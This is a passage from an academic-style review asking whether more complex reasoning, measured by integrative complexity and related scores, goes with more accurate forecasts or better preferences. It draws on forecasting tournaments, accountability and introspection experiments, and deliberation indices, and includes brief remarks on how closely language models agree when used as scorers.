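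Much of the agreement also came from using the same rubric. When each model wrote its own, their scores correlated at only about .24. Sharing just the dimension names restored 62% of the total agreement. Song and colleagues also found that the models usually agreed less after setting out their knowledge, and conclude that the earlier agreement was mostly superficial. I'm less convinced, because the models were also writing their own rubrics, which would lower agreement anyway. The tutoring example is clearer, though it is only one text.

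Other studies also find that models agree closely with each other. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026), models from five companies rated the complexity of 44 decision scenarios, and their ratings had an intraclass correlation of .997. The paper describes this as evidence of consistency, not correctness. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), models and people assessed graduate students' English writing, and the models agreed with each other more than with people in almost every comparison.

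Models don't always agree with each other, however. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) compared agreement among models with agreement among human coders on six features of rituals, and the models agreed less on all six. Low agreement is a useful warning, because models that disagree can't all be right.

Checking automated scores against human ratings helps only if the raters are judging the right thing. In Karvetski and colleagues' data, human ratings of the forecasters' explanations correlated at .62 with a measure of length, although longer explanations didn't come with more accurate individual forecasts. A model trained to match those ratings could also learn to score longer explanations higher.

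*Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) addresses Tetlock and colleagues' question about who is right by having an independent expert judge the codes when human coders and models disagree about a text. The expert doesn't know which codes came from a person. Researchers could do the same with integrative complexity by having an expert rescore the passages where coders and a model disagree most, including some that people wrote with AI.

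## Do people who reason more complexly make more accurate judgments?

Researchers who ask whether complex reasoning is more accurate have mostly studied predictions, because they can check those against what happens. A year after closing the centre, Mara's city could check her prediction that the buses would run on time, but nobody can check in the same way whether she is right to want the closure.

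A common way to grade a prediction is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If Mara gives an 80% chance that the buses will run on time and they do, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If they don't, she scores 0.8² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and people do best on average by stating the probability they really believe.

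### Political experts and their forecasts

Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s. His book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), covers tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. As a group, they failed to beat simple rules such as predicting that recent trends would continue.

Among the experts Tetlock studied, "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are wary of all of them, made more accurate forecasts than "hedgehogs", who explain most events by one big idea. He borrowed both labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. The result fits the view that complex thinkers judge better, but Tetlock sorted the experts mainly by a questionnaire about how they think, so it is only indirect evidence that people whose writing is more complex judge better.

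Knowing a subject well improved accuracy less reliably. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

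### What accurate forecasters write

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) tested the link with complexity more directly in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. They used AutoIC, the program that rates complexity from words and phrases, to score the reasons people gave for their forecasts in tournaments run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

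One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster wrote that North Korea had fired shorter-range weapons in May, wasn't afraid to test and would probably do so again. AutoIC scored this 1.5. Another wrote that North Korea might want to regain President Trump's attention, as it had with its tests in 2017, but that too much attention could get it into trouble with China. This forecaster thought a launch was possible but not very likely, and scored 4. North Korea tested only short-range missiles in that period, so the second forecaster was closer. But it launched a medium-range missile on 2 October. A launch three days earlier would have made the first forecaster right.

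Single forecasts depend too much on luck, so the researchers averaged many for each person. Their first study included 485 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who wrote 27,507 rationales averaging 73 words. They compared each forecast with the consensus forecast for the same question on the same day, so that people gained no advantage by choosing easy questions.

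The second study used 69,263 rationales from the Good Judgment Project, which ran from 2010 to 2015. It included the "superforecasters", whom the project had selected for their accuracy in earlier years. The researchers scored each person separately for each year, which gave 1,948 cases.

| Feature of a person's rationales | Correlation with accuracy, first study | Correlation with accuracy, second study |
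|---|---|---|
| Integrative complexity | .17 | .28 |
| Dialectical complexity | .20 | .28 |
| Use of comparison classes | .18 | .32 |
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | .17 | .03 |

These associations are modest. Complexity accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy in the first study and 8% in the second. If you picked two forecasters at random, the one who wrote more complexly would be the more accurate roughly 55 times in 100 in the first study and 59 in the second. The true association may be somewhat stronger, because errors in AutoIC's scores would tend to weaken the measured one.

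In the first study, accuracy was more strongly correlated with dialectical complexity, which reflects seeing merit in opposing views, than with elaborative complexity, which reflects developing a single view. The correlation for elaborative complexity was only .11. Karvetski and colleagues had expected this difference, because forecasters in these tournaments are more often overconfident than underconfident, and taking the other side seriously tends to make people less sure. Hedging alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the use of tentative words predicted accuracy in only one of the studies.

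The strongest predictor of accuracy in the second study was the use of comparison classes, or asking how often similar things have happened before. One forecaster wrote only that North Korea's last known launch of this kind was in 2017. That sentence would score at most 1 for complexity, yet remarks of this sort were at least as strongly associated with accuracy as complexity was.

### Why the correlation doesn't establish a cause

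Longer rationales give AutoIC more chances to find a phrase on its lists, and in the first study complexity and word count correlated at more than .70. Word count correlated with accuracy at .12. If the correlation between complexity and word count was exactly .70, holding word count constant would reduce the correlation between complexity and accuracy from .17 to about .12. So length probably explains only some of the association.

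In the second study, superforecasters had also received training and worked in teams, both of which are known to improve accuracy. People in teams had to justify their forecasts to one another, which gave them a reason to write more and to mention other views. After adjusting for text length, training and teamwork, superforecasters scored 0.11 points higher on the seven-point complexity scale, the same increase associated with about 16 extra words.

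People who research a question thoroughly may both forecast it better and have more to write about it. The forecast can also shape the rationale. Someone who forecasts 60% needs to explain why it isn't 90%, so they will probably write "however" even if the number was a hunch.

The second sample was also unusual. The project randomly assigned 2,400 people to conditions in its first year, but this analysis includes only 69 of them, because it required at least ten forecasts with written reasons. Some of the others had traded in a prediction market, where written reasons mattered less. The results may therefore not apply to people who don't want to explain their forecasts.

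### Expecting to justify a judgment

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing how people think and then checking their accuracy. Psychologists have often done this by leading people to expect that they will have to justify their views to someone else, which is called accountability.

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict those people's other answers. Participants who expected to justify their judgments predicted more accurately and were more realistic about how likely they were to be right. They also thought in more complex ways, which statistically helped to account for both improvements. This is better evidence than a correlation among forecasters, because the researchers manipulated accountability.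 But they didn't manipulate how complexly people thought, so accountability may have made people pay closer attention, which could have improved both their accuracy and their complexity scores.

Accountability seems to have this effect mainly when people don't know what their audience thinks and learn, before they see the evidence, that they will have to justify themselves. They then look for objections in advance. If they know the audience's opinion, they can prepare to agree with it instead.

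Becoming less sure improves a judgment only if the person was too sure before. Suppose someone gives a probability of 95% to predictions that come true 80% of the time. Their average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² ≈ 0.18. If thinking about objections lowers their probability to 80%, the score improves to 0.16. But if the predictions come true 95% of the time, the same change worsens the score from about 0.05 to 0.07.

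Later experiments have found less benefit. Ruscio (2000) had 112 people make clinical predictions like those psychologists make about patients. Accountability made their confidence more appropriate under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) taught people to make judgments from several cues and had them justify some of these judgments, chosen at random. They expected this to help in a task that required weighing and combining the cues, and to hurt in one that required remembering earlier cases. Having to justify judgments did not change accuracy in either task, though people were less confident when they had to do so.

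Results from the forecasting tournaments are similar. In the project's fourth year, some forecasters knew they would be judged on how well their reasoning followed a set of guidelines. Trained teams in this condition wrote 73 words per rationale, compared with 54 for other trained teams, but were no more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that, across all four years, this kind of accountability improved accuracy by 0.04 standard deviations, less than half as much as training did.

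Accountability seems to affect confidence more reliably than accuracy. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) organise their review, *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, around when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

### When irrelevant facts count

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, showed how accountability can do harm. They studied the dilution effect, in which adding irrelevant facts to a relevant one leads people to make less extreme predictions.

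The researchers gave 160 students a description of Robert, another student, and asked them to predict his grade point average. Some learned only how many hours he studied each week, either 31 or 3. Others also learned that he was cheerful, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for more than two months. The researchers chose these extra facts because at least 80% of a separate group of students considered them useless for predicting grades. They told participants to predict 3.0, roughly the average at their university, if they felt they had no useful information.

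To see how dilution works, suppose that studying 31 hours a week points to an average of 3.6. Four irrelevant facts should get no weight, so the prediction should stay at 3.6. But someone might treat each of them as a sign of an average student and take the mean of all five:

(3.6 + 3.0 + 3.0 + 3.0 + 3.0) / 5 = 3.12

The study hours are as informative as before, but they now supply only a fifth of the judgment.

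Half the participants expected to be interviewed afterwards about how they had formed their impressions, and signed a form agreeing to have the interview recorded. The others knew their answers were confidential. Everyone wrote down their thoughts about Robert before making a prediction, and two coders scored those thoughts for integrative complexity. The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0 and the average complexity score.

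| What participants learned | Distance, not accountable | Distance, accountable | Complexity, not accountable | Complexity, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.50 | 2.10 |
| Study hours and facts that contradicted them | 0.18 | 0.08 | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| Study hours and facts that supported them | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.45 | 2.05 |

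If people averaged what they read, the study hours kept about 55% of their weight among participants who weren't accountable (0.32 out of 0.58) and 18% among those who were (0.11 out of 0.62). The same calculation gives 62% and 18% for participants' judgments of how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

Caution can't explain the whole pattern, because people who expected an interview made more extreme predictions than the others when the extra facts supported an extreme answer. If they had just wanted to avoid extreme answers, they would have moved towards the middle in every condition.

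The thoughts participants wrote down show how the dilution happened. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would harm his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial. A third thought that someone who played sports must have plenty of energy, which would help. When the facts were irrelevant, people with higher complexity scores made less extreme predictions, with a correlation of −.46 in both tasks. Complexity accounted for only part of the effect of accountability, which weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers adjusted for complexity.

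Tetlock and Boettger raise an objection to calling this an error. In ordinary conversation, people don't mention irrelevant things, so participants could reasonably have assumed that the researchers mentioned the tennis for a reason. Those who expected an interview had more reason to use everything they had read.

There is also no record of Robert's real grades to compare the predictions with. If people overrate study hours as a guide to grades, some of the diluted predictions may have been closer to the truth by accident. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that accountability makes people use irrelevant information, but weaker evidence that it makes their predictions less accurate. It still rules out the idea that more complex thinking always improves judgment, because giving weight to a useless fact can't be what makes a prediction better.

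### The debate over slavery

People can also give weight to the wrong things in a moral argument. Tetlock, Armor and Peterson examined this possibility in a 1994 study of political figures in the United States before the Civil War. The figures ranged from abolitionists, who demanded an end to slavery, to its most committed defenders. Two groups held positions in between. Free-Soil Republicans would have allowed slavery where it already existed but stopped it from spreading, and Democrats who supported President James Buchanan would have let it spread to new territories.

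*Flattering and Unflattering Personality Portraits of Integratively Simple and Complex Managers* (Tetlock, Peterson and Berry, 1993) summarizes a finding that, in the debate over slavery before the American Civil War, complex thinkers were more common in the two middle groups and simple thinkers at both extremes. The middle groups wanted compromises that would preserve the Union and avoid war but would also have allowed slavery to continue in many states.

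Tetlock explains patterns like this with the value pluralism model, which holds that people think in complex ways when two values they care about conflict and they can't easily put one first. A Free-Soil Republican who hated slavery but feared a war had to work out how much of one evil to accept to avoid the other. An abolitionist who thought nothing could justify slavery did not face this trade-off.

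A person's complexity score therefore depends partly on what they value. A politician could score higher by giving weight to the interests of slaveholders, just as the students scored higher by finding a use for Robert's tennis. The abolitionists gave those interests little or no weight, and most people today would say they were right to do so.

Complexity scores can't distinguish abolitionists from slavery's firmest defenders, because simple thinkers were common in both groups. Someone in the 1850s who chose a moral position by how complex its supporters' reasoning was would have settled on a compromise on slavery. Looking for simple reasoning instead would not have helped them choose between ending slavery and defending it to the last.

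A defender of the moderates could reply that they reasoned well and were trying to prevent a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. That may be a good argument, but it depends on the likely consequences of each policy and how good or bad they would be, which the complexity score doesn't measure. Complex thinkers may also have been on the right side more often in other debates. To show that, a researcher would need an independent way to decide which side was right, which would make the complexity score unnecessary for that purpose.

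### Complex and simple managers

If complexity were simply a sign of good judgment, we might expect complex thinkers to impress people who watch them work. Tetlock and colleagues had 131 Berkeley business students write stories about six ambiguous pictures, such as one of a worker at a desk. Coders gave the stories complexity scores, which averaged 2.2. The students also filled in personality questionnaires, and 94 of them spent a weekend doing interviews, group discussions and management exercises in front of trained observers who didn't know their complexity scores.

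| | Favourable traits | Unfavourable traits |
|---|---|---|
| More complex students | Creative, independent, open to new experiences, ready to take the initiative | Hostile, exploitative, narcissistic, undependable |
| Less complex students | Warm, considerate, orderly, dependable | Suggestible, conforming, less original |

Most of the correlations behind the table are between .2 and .4. The results also depend on who rated the traits. Complex students described themselves as empathic, but the personality observers rated them less sympathetic and considerate than other students. The managerial observers rated them higher on initiative and objectivity about themselves.

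Only those two of the 15 managerial dimensions were significantly linked to complexity, and with that many tests, about one would be significant by chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that complex people manage better. The personality results are harder to attribute to chance. In one set of 100 descriptions that the personality observers used, 18 were significantly linked to complexity, compared with about five expected by chance.

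The observers' expectations may have affected the ratings. They judged more complex women to be less warm, with a correlation of −.43, while the correlation for men was only −.05. The results also conflict with the later account by Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, which lists warmth among the qualities that go with complexity.

Intelligence doesn't explain the results, because complexity had almost no correlation with the students' scores on the business school admission test. The usual link between complexity and intelligence tends to disappear in groups whose average ability is well above the population's, which makes the weak correlation less surprising.

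### When complexity helps

Complex thinking should help most when several considerations affect the answer, none of them settles it, and people would otherwise be overconfident. Questions about world politics often fit this description. For example, a forecaster who considers North Korea's wish for attention but not China's likely reaction will probably give too high a probability.

Both kinds of question come up in Mara's city. Whether shops would lose trade after a closure depends on the buses, the parking outside the centre, the growth of online shopping and what happened in other cities that tried it. Someone who considers how these interact will probably make a better forecast than someone who thinks only about parking. Whether a new double-decker bus will fit under the railway bridge depends on two measurements. Considering the drivers' experience and the bridge's long history of minor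 repairs would make the reasoning more complex, but it shouldn't change the answer.

In other research, Tetlock also found that complex thinkers tended to put off difficult decisions or pass them on to someone else, while a simple thinker may see sooner that more thought won't help. Suedfeld and colleagues report that some people are better than others at adjusting their complexity to the situation, and that this affects their decisions and careers. For example, a manager who can do this might spend much longer deciding where to build a factory than which printer to buy.

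A single complexity score can't show whether someone can tell relevant considerations from irrelevant ones, because coders score how the person connects considerations without checking their relevance. A participant who wrote that a student named Robert was superficial because he was cheerful, but that his energy would make up for it, could earn a higher score than one who wrote only that Robert studied 31 hours a week and would do well.

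## Does richer reasoning indicate better preferences?

Suppose Mara answers the survey, spends ten minutes with a reflection aid and then answers again. The first time, she gives three reasons for closing the centre to cars and one against. The second time, she gives four on each side, explains how safety conflicts with trade, and says that she would now close the centre only at weekends. Her argument repertoire has doubled and her complexity score has risen from 3 to 5. The aid's designer would like to conclude that her new preference is better.

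That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The aid enriched the reasons Mara states.
2. The reasons she states reflect the considerations that formed her preference.
3. Those considerations bear on what she values.
4. Taking them into account improved her preference.

Mara's scores are evidence only for the first premise, and only if her reasons are her own rather than repeated from the aid. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Even if one of them is false, Mara's preference could still have improved. She might have learned a fact from the aid that changed her mind and never written it down. But then the improvement would have nothing to do with her higher scores.

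The fourth premise also needs a standard for what makes a preference better. Events can't prove a preference right or wrong, so researchers have tried other standards, such as agreement with experts, satisfaction with the choice weeks later, and fit with the person's other views.

### The case for reflection

Many theorists of deliberative democracy think a preference is better grounded if the person knew the reasons on the other side when forming it. If Mara has never thought about the shops, she might stop supporting closure the first time a shopkeeper explains the problem to her. That is less likely if she has already considered the shops, one of the main objections to closure, and still wants it.

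People don't necessarily need a discussion for this. The political theorist Robert Goodin introduced the idea of "deliberation within", which Li and colleagues describe as taking in new information, weighing competing considerations and imagining other people's perspectives, all in one's own head. In a city of half a million people, Mara can't talk to everyone a closure would affect, but she can try to imagine how it would look to a delivery driver.

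In a study of citizens' juries, Goodin and Niemeyer found that jurors' attitudes changed more while they were gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussion. This suggests that much of deliberation can happen privately. It is weaker evidence for the effect of reflection alone, because the jurors knew they would soon discuss the issue with one another. It also doesn't show that the new attitudes were better. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, warn against treating opinion change as a sign of good deliberation, since groups can also push their members towards extremes.

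The kind of reflection seems to matter too. In a 2013 experiment that Li and colleagues cite, Fernbach and co-authors found that asking people to explain step by step how a policy works exposed how little they knew and made their views less extreme. Listing reasons for a position didn't have the same effect. If Mara tried to explain how closing six streets would make the buses punctual, she might discover that she didn't know. A count of her reasons wouldn't reflect that discovery, and might even fall if she deleted the point about the buses.

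### Do people know their own reasons?

The second premise has been in dispute since the 1970s, when the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the rightmost pair but said they chose it for its quality, and those asked whether position had influenced them denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour and instead explain it with a plausible theory, much as an onlooker would.

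In experiments on choice blindness, people explain choices they didn't make. For *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stall in a supermarket and asked shoppers which of two jams, or two teas, they preferred. The shoppers then tried their favourite again and explained why they had chosen it. But each container had a compartment at either end, and the researchers had secretly turned the containers over, so the shoppers were now sampling the one they had rejected. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. They were just as confident about their choice after a switch as without one, according to The Psychologist, a British magazine.

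When a shopper explains their choice of jam by praising the one they turned down a minute earlier, the explanation can't be accurate. If Mara's explanations work the same way, her eight reasons may show what sounds sensible to her but nothing about why she favours a weekend closure.

But the shoppers were tasting the second jam as they spoke, so some may have been accurately describing what they liked about it. Many probably didn't care much which jam they got. So we can't use the proportion who missed the switch to estimate how often people misreport their reasons for a political opinion.

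Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, defend people's reports more generally. They note that people usually look at a row of items from left to right. Someone who compares each pair of stockings with the one before, and switches whenever the new pair seems no worse, will end up with the last one. That person is right to say they chose by quality and that position didn't matter to them. They compare this to someone who views one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. We wouldn't say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

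The same argument applies to Mara's past. Perhaps she first turned against cars because a driver once knocked her down. If that accident convinced her that the streets are dangerous, and she supports closure today because of that belief, then "children could cross the street safely" is a fair account of her reasons even though it leaves out the accident.

A commentator on Newell and Shanks makes a different objection to the stocking experiment. The stockings were identical, so people had no good reason to choose one over another, and asking them to explain their choice was "a virtual invitation to confabulation". This makes the experiment a poor test of introspection, since people may report their reasons accurately when they have some.

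This is a good reply, but it only partly helps researchers who score political reasoning. The commentator also lists hard cases, where the reasons don't clearly favour one option, as poor conditions for introspection, and researchers mostly ask for reasons on questions of that kind.

Other research compares the reasons people state with a statistical estimate of the ones they use. In one study that Newell and Shanks review, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts such as age and cholesterol level. The researchers used these decisions to estimate how much weight each doctor had given to each fact. Ten months later, they showed each doctor twelve bar charts of such weights, including the doctor's own, and asked for the three that seemed closest to how they made decisions. Doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with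 25% by chance, so they had some insight into their own judgment, but it was limited.

When people state the weights themselves, they often do worse. Among 13 stockbrokers, the correlation between stated and estimated weights was only .34. People tend to overrate minor factors and say they relied on more factors than their decisions reveal. Newell and Shanks suspect that this is partly due to the methods, because people usually state their weights only once, after dozens or hundreds of decisions. In an experiment where participants rated each factor right after each prediction, their ratings matched the estimated weights well.

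The tendency to name too many factors can inflate argument repertoire, which counts all eight of Mara's reasons even if only two made any difference to her. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking people to rate how much each reason mattered soon after they decide.

### Jam, courses and posters

Giving reasons can also change the preference. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate five strawberry jams. The jams had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45 in a magazine's test by seven trained tasters, according to a teaching guide from JoVE, a publisher of research-methods videos. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject.

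The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which comes from a later book by Newell and Shanks, reports that the students' rankings had a correlation of .55 with the experts' when the students hadn't analysed their reasons, and only .11 when they had. A ranking that matched the experts' except for swapping the best jam with the third best would have a correlation of .6. Swapping the best with the fourth best would reduce it to .1.

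In a second study, 243 students chose university courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, and that evaluating every feature makes the options look more alike. The result for students who evaluated every feature is hard to reconcile with the idea that more thorough consideration leads to better preferences, because their method was about as thorough as a person can be.

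Newell and Shanks raise several doubts about the jam study. Most participants tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up the flavours. In an early version, five people explained each jam straight after tasting it, and their rankings were closer to the experts', but that is too few people to tell us much. Participants may also have tried to make their ratings consistent with what they had just written.

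A more basic problem with the standard is that a student who prefers the jam that experts ranked 44th isn't obviously making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, accepted this objection and looked for a standard that came from the participants themselves.

Researchers showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the students wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters, and the experimenter surprised the students by letting each of them choose one in private to take home. About three and a half weeks later, another researcher phoned to ask whether they still had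 the poster, had hung it up and would keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it.

Of the 21 students who hadn't analysed their reasons, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. Those who had analysed their reasons were also less satisfied later, although just before choosing they had liked the poster they were about to take at least as much as the other group did. On a scale where 0 was the average for all the students, their satisfaction averaged −0.26 and the other group's averaged 0.26.

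Students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, but nearly equal numbers for and against the paintings, probably because it is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is beautiful about a Monet. Their ratings then followed the reasons they had written, with an average correlation of .93. Wilson and colleagues think that the students adopted the attitude their reasons implied, then lost it once the poster was on the wall.

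If that is right, the second premise was true of these students and the fourth was false. Their stated reasons shaped their preferences, but the new preferences were worse by the students' own later standard. So evidence that an aid's users mean what they write would not be enough to show that the aid has helped them.

The experiment is small, and one result doesn't fit the explanation well. Students who analysed their reasons and still chose a painting should have been as happy as those who chose a painting without analysing their reasons, because both groups ended up with the same kind of poster. Their average satisfaction was −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the other group. This difference may mean nothing, because one group had only 14 students and membership depended partly on the students' own choices. It could also mean that analysing reasons lowers satisfaction in some other way.

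Wilson and colleagues don't expect this result with can openers, because the reasons people can put into words for liking a can opener are probably the real ones. They also expect a weaker effect among people who know the subject. Analysing reasons lowered average satisfaction from 0.21 to −0.54 among students who had taken few art courses, and from 0.14 to −0.02 among those who had taken more. The difference between these two drops wasn't statistically significant, but it matches an earlier study in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not those of people who knew a lot. People who know little about a subject are also the ones designers of reflection aids would most like to help.

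Mara's question falls between the can opener and the Monet, because she can easily describe the buses and the shops but perhaps not what the square would feel like without traffic. If she cares most about that feeling, asking her for reasons could lead her to neglect it.

The argument against analysing reasons also depends on the first reaction being good. It may have been a prejudice, and Wilson and colleagues mention racial prejudice as a feeling people would do well to examine.

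Researchers have found much less support for the stronger claim that people choose better when they don't think at all. In a well-known experiment by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, participants read ten or more facts about each of four cars, in random order. Of those who then solved puzzles for a few minutes, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who spent the time thinking about the choice. Many later studies failed to replicate this. In one with almost 400 participants, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had thought about it. Other researchers asked people how important each feature was to them and found that most had chosen the car that best matched their answers, regardless of how they had spent the time.

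These failed replications count against a general rule that careful thought makes preferences worse. They don't undermine the poster study, because thinking a choice over is different from writing down reasons for it. The last result also gives some support to the third premise, at least for cars, since it suggests that people can think about a choice and still keep in mind what they care about.

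### Reasoning to persuade other people

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have proposed an explanation for why people produce reasons that mislead them, called the argumentative theory of reasoning. They think humans evolved the ability to reason mainly to convince others and to judge others' arguments. On this view, someone who reasons alone will mostly collect support for what they already think, because nobody is there to object. The habit works well in a group, where each person argues one side and the others look for mistakes.

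If Mercier and Sperber are right, the number of reasons Mara gives for her own side is poor evidence of how she reached her view. She could favour closure for no particular reason and still produce three good arguments within a minute when asked to explain herself. Reasons she gives against her view are better evidence of reflection, because someone who only wanted to win an argument would have less use for them, though a skilled debater learns them anyway.

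The theory and Goodin's hopes for deliberation within are easier to reconcile than they seem. The citizens' jurors who changed their minds before the formal discussion had received information from other people and expected to face other people's arguments, so they weren't reasoning in isolation. Li and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that asks questions could play a similar role for someone thinking alone.

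The aid would have to prompt Mara to consider what a shopkeeper would say to her view, though, so that she has something to answer. Prompting her to explain her view more fully would invite the one-sided search that Mercier and Sperber describe. If they are right that people judge arguments better than they produce them, she may gain more from evaluating a real shopkeeper's objection than from inventing one.

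Even if the theory is right, a reason that Mara thought of afterwards can still be a good reason for closure, and it might keep her from giving up a sensible view. But it isn't evidence that she reached the view by reasoning.

### When values don't conflict

The third and fourth premises depend on what the person cares about. According to Tetlock's value pluralism model, complexity scores do too, because complex thinking comes from conflicts between values. The model assumes that people resolve these conflicts with as little effort as possible. They can play down one value if the other matters much more to them, but if both matter about equally, they can't do this convincingly and have to differentiate a policy's effects on each value and integrate them.

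Tetlock tested the model on the interviews with British members of Parliament that he had scored for complexity. He took each political movement's values from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who classified the main ideologies of the twentieth century by the importance they place on freedom and equality.

| Ideology | Freedom | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic socialism | High | High |
| Laissez-faire capitalism | High | Low |
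| Communism | Low | High |
| Fascism | Low | Low |

Only democratic socialists rate both freedom and equality highly, and the two values often conflict in economic policy. For example, a tax that makes people more equal leaves some of them less free to spend what they earn. The model therefore predicts that moderate socialists will reason in the most complex ways, ahead of moderate conservatives, and that people at both extremes will reason in less complex ways.

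Tetlock found that moderate socialists had the highest scores, followed by moderate conservatives, and then by extreme conservatives and extreme socialists, who didn't differ significantly from each other. The pattern remained after he adjusted for various other beliefs and attitudes. He had found something similar in speeches by United States senators, but those could have reflected how the senators wanted to sound. The British interviews, however, were confidential, and some members criticised their own parties in them.

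This supports the model fairly well, but the test is indirect. Tetlock inferred the politicians' values from their ideology and didn't measure how much each cared about freedom and equality. Moderate socialists may differ from the others in other ways that make them speak in more complex terms.

The model implies that a simple answer can be the right one for the person who gives it. For the neighbour whose daughter has asthma, cleaner air may outweigh all the other effects of a closure. Suppose she gives clean air a weight of 10 and the shops' trade a weight of 1, and thinks closure would improve the air by 3 points and reduce trade by 4. Closure then has a net score of 10 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 26. She could raise her complexity score by writing a long paragraph about the shops, but her answer would change only if she expected trade to fall by more than 30 points.

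A reflection aid could also raise her score by leading her to care more about the shops. Whether that would be an improvement is a moral question. She may have been selfish and ought to care about the shopkeepers' livelihoods, or she may have been right to put her daughter first and the aid led her into a compromise she will regret.

A low score may also mean that someone cares equally about two things but hasn't noticed that they conflict. Tomas, who wrote only about the benefits of closure, might care a lot about local shops but not have thought of them. An aid that reminded him of them would then help him apply his own values, and this is the clearest case in which richer reasoning does indicate a better preference. A coder can't tell from their answers alone whether Tomas has overlooked something or is more like the neighbour. Researchers would have to ask both of them separately what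 they care about, ideally before either uses the aid.

### Do considerations and preferences fit together?

The Deliberative Reason Index comes closer to testing the link between considerations and preferences, because it doesn't rely on the reasons people write down. Researchers take 20 to 40 statements about the issue from public debate, including both facts and values. Participants say how far they agree with each statement, then rank a set of policies, usually fewer than ten. A citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, considered a rough track through the Daintree rainforest. One of the statements was "The most important use of the Bloomfield Track is for tourism", and the five policies ranged from surfacing the track to closing it and restoring the land.

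To calculate the index, researchers measure how strongly each pair of people's answers about the statements correlate, and how strongly their policy rankings correlate. If both people connect considerations to policies in the same way, the two correlations should be similar, meaning that they agree about what to do about as much as they agree about the issue.

Flechtner writes the index as a formula:

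DRI = 1 − (2 / *n*) × Σ |*c* − *p*|

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *c* is a pair's correlation on considerations and *p* is its correlation on preferences. The vertical bars give the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, and Σ adds up these sizes over all pairs.

Suppose Mara and Tomas join a citizens' assembly. They agree closely on the considerations (a correlation of 0.8) but rank the policies quite differently (a correlation of 0.2). The difference is 0.6, so the pair's score is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2.

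| Pair | Considerations | Preferences | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara and Tomas | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Mara and Lena | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tomas and Lena | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The average difference is 0.8 / 3 ≈ 0.27, which gives the group a score of about 0.47. The index doesn't measure consensus. Mara and Lena disagree about most things but get the best possible score, because they disagree about the policies exactly as much as about the issue.

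Flechtner gives the range of the index as −1 to 1, but the formula allows lower scores. Two people who agreed completely on the considerations but ranked the policies in opposite orders would have correlations of 1 and −1, which gives a score of 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. Scores that low are unlikely in practice.

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index before and after 19 deliberative forums, and it rose in 16 of them. The Queensland jury went from −0.07 to 0.49. Before deliberating, its members agreed about the rainforest more than their policy rankings suggested. Niemeyer and colleagues blame misleading claims from environmentalists and developers for splitting people into camps. After deliberating, the jurors ranked the policies in a way that fitted the views they already shared. They seem to have brought their preferences into line with their own views.

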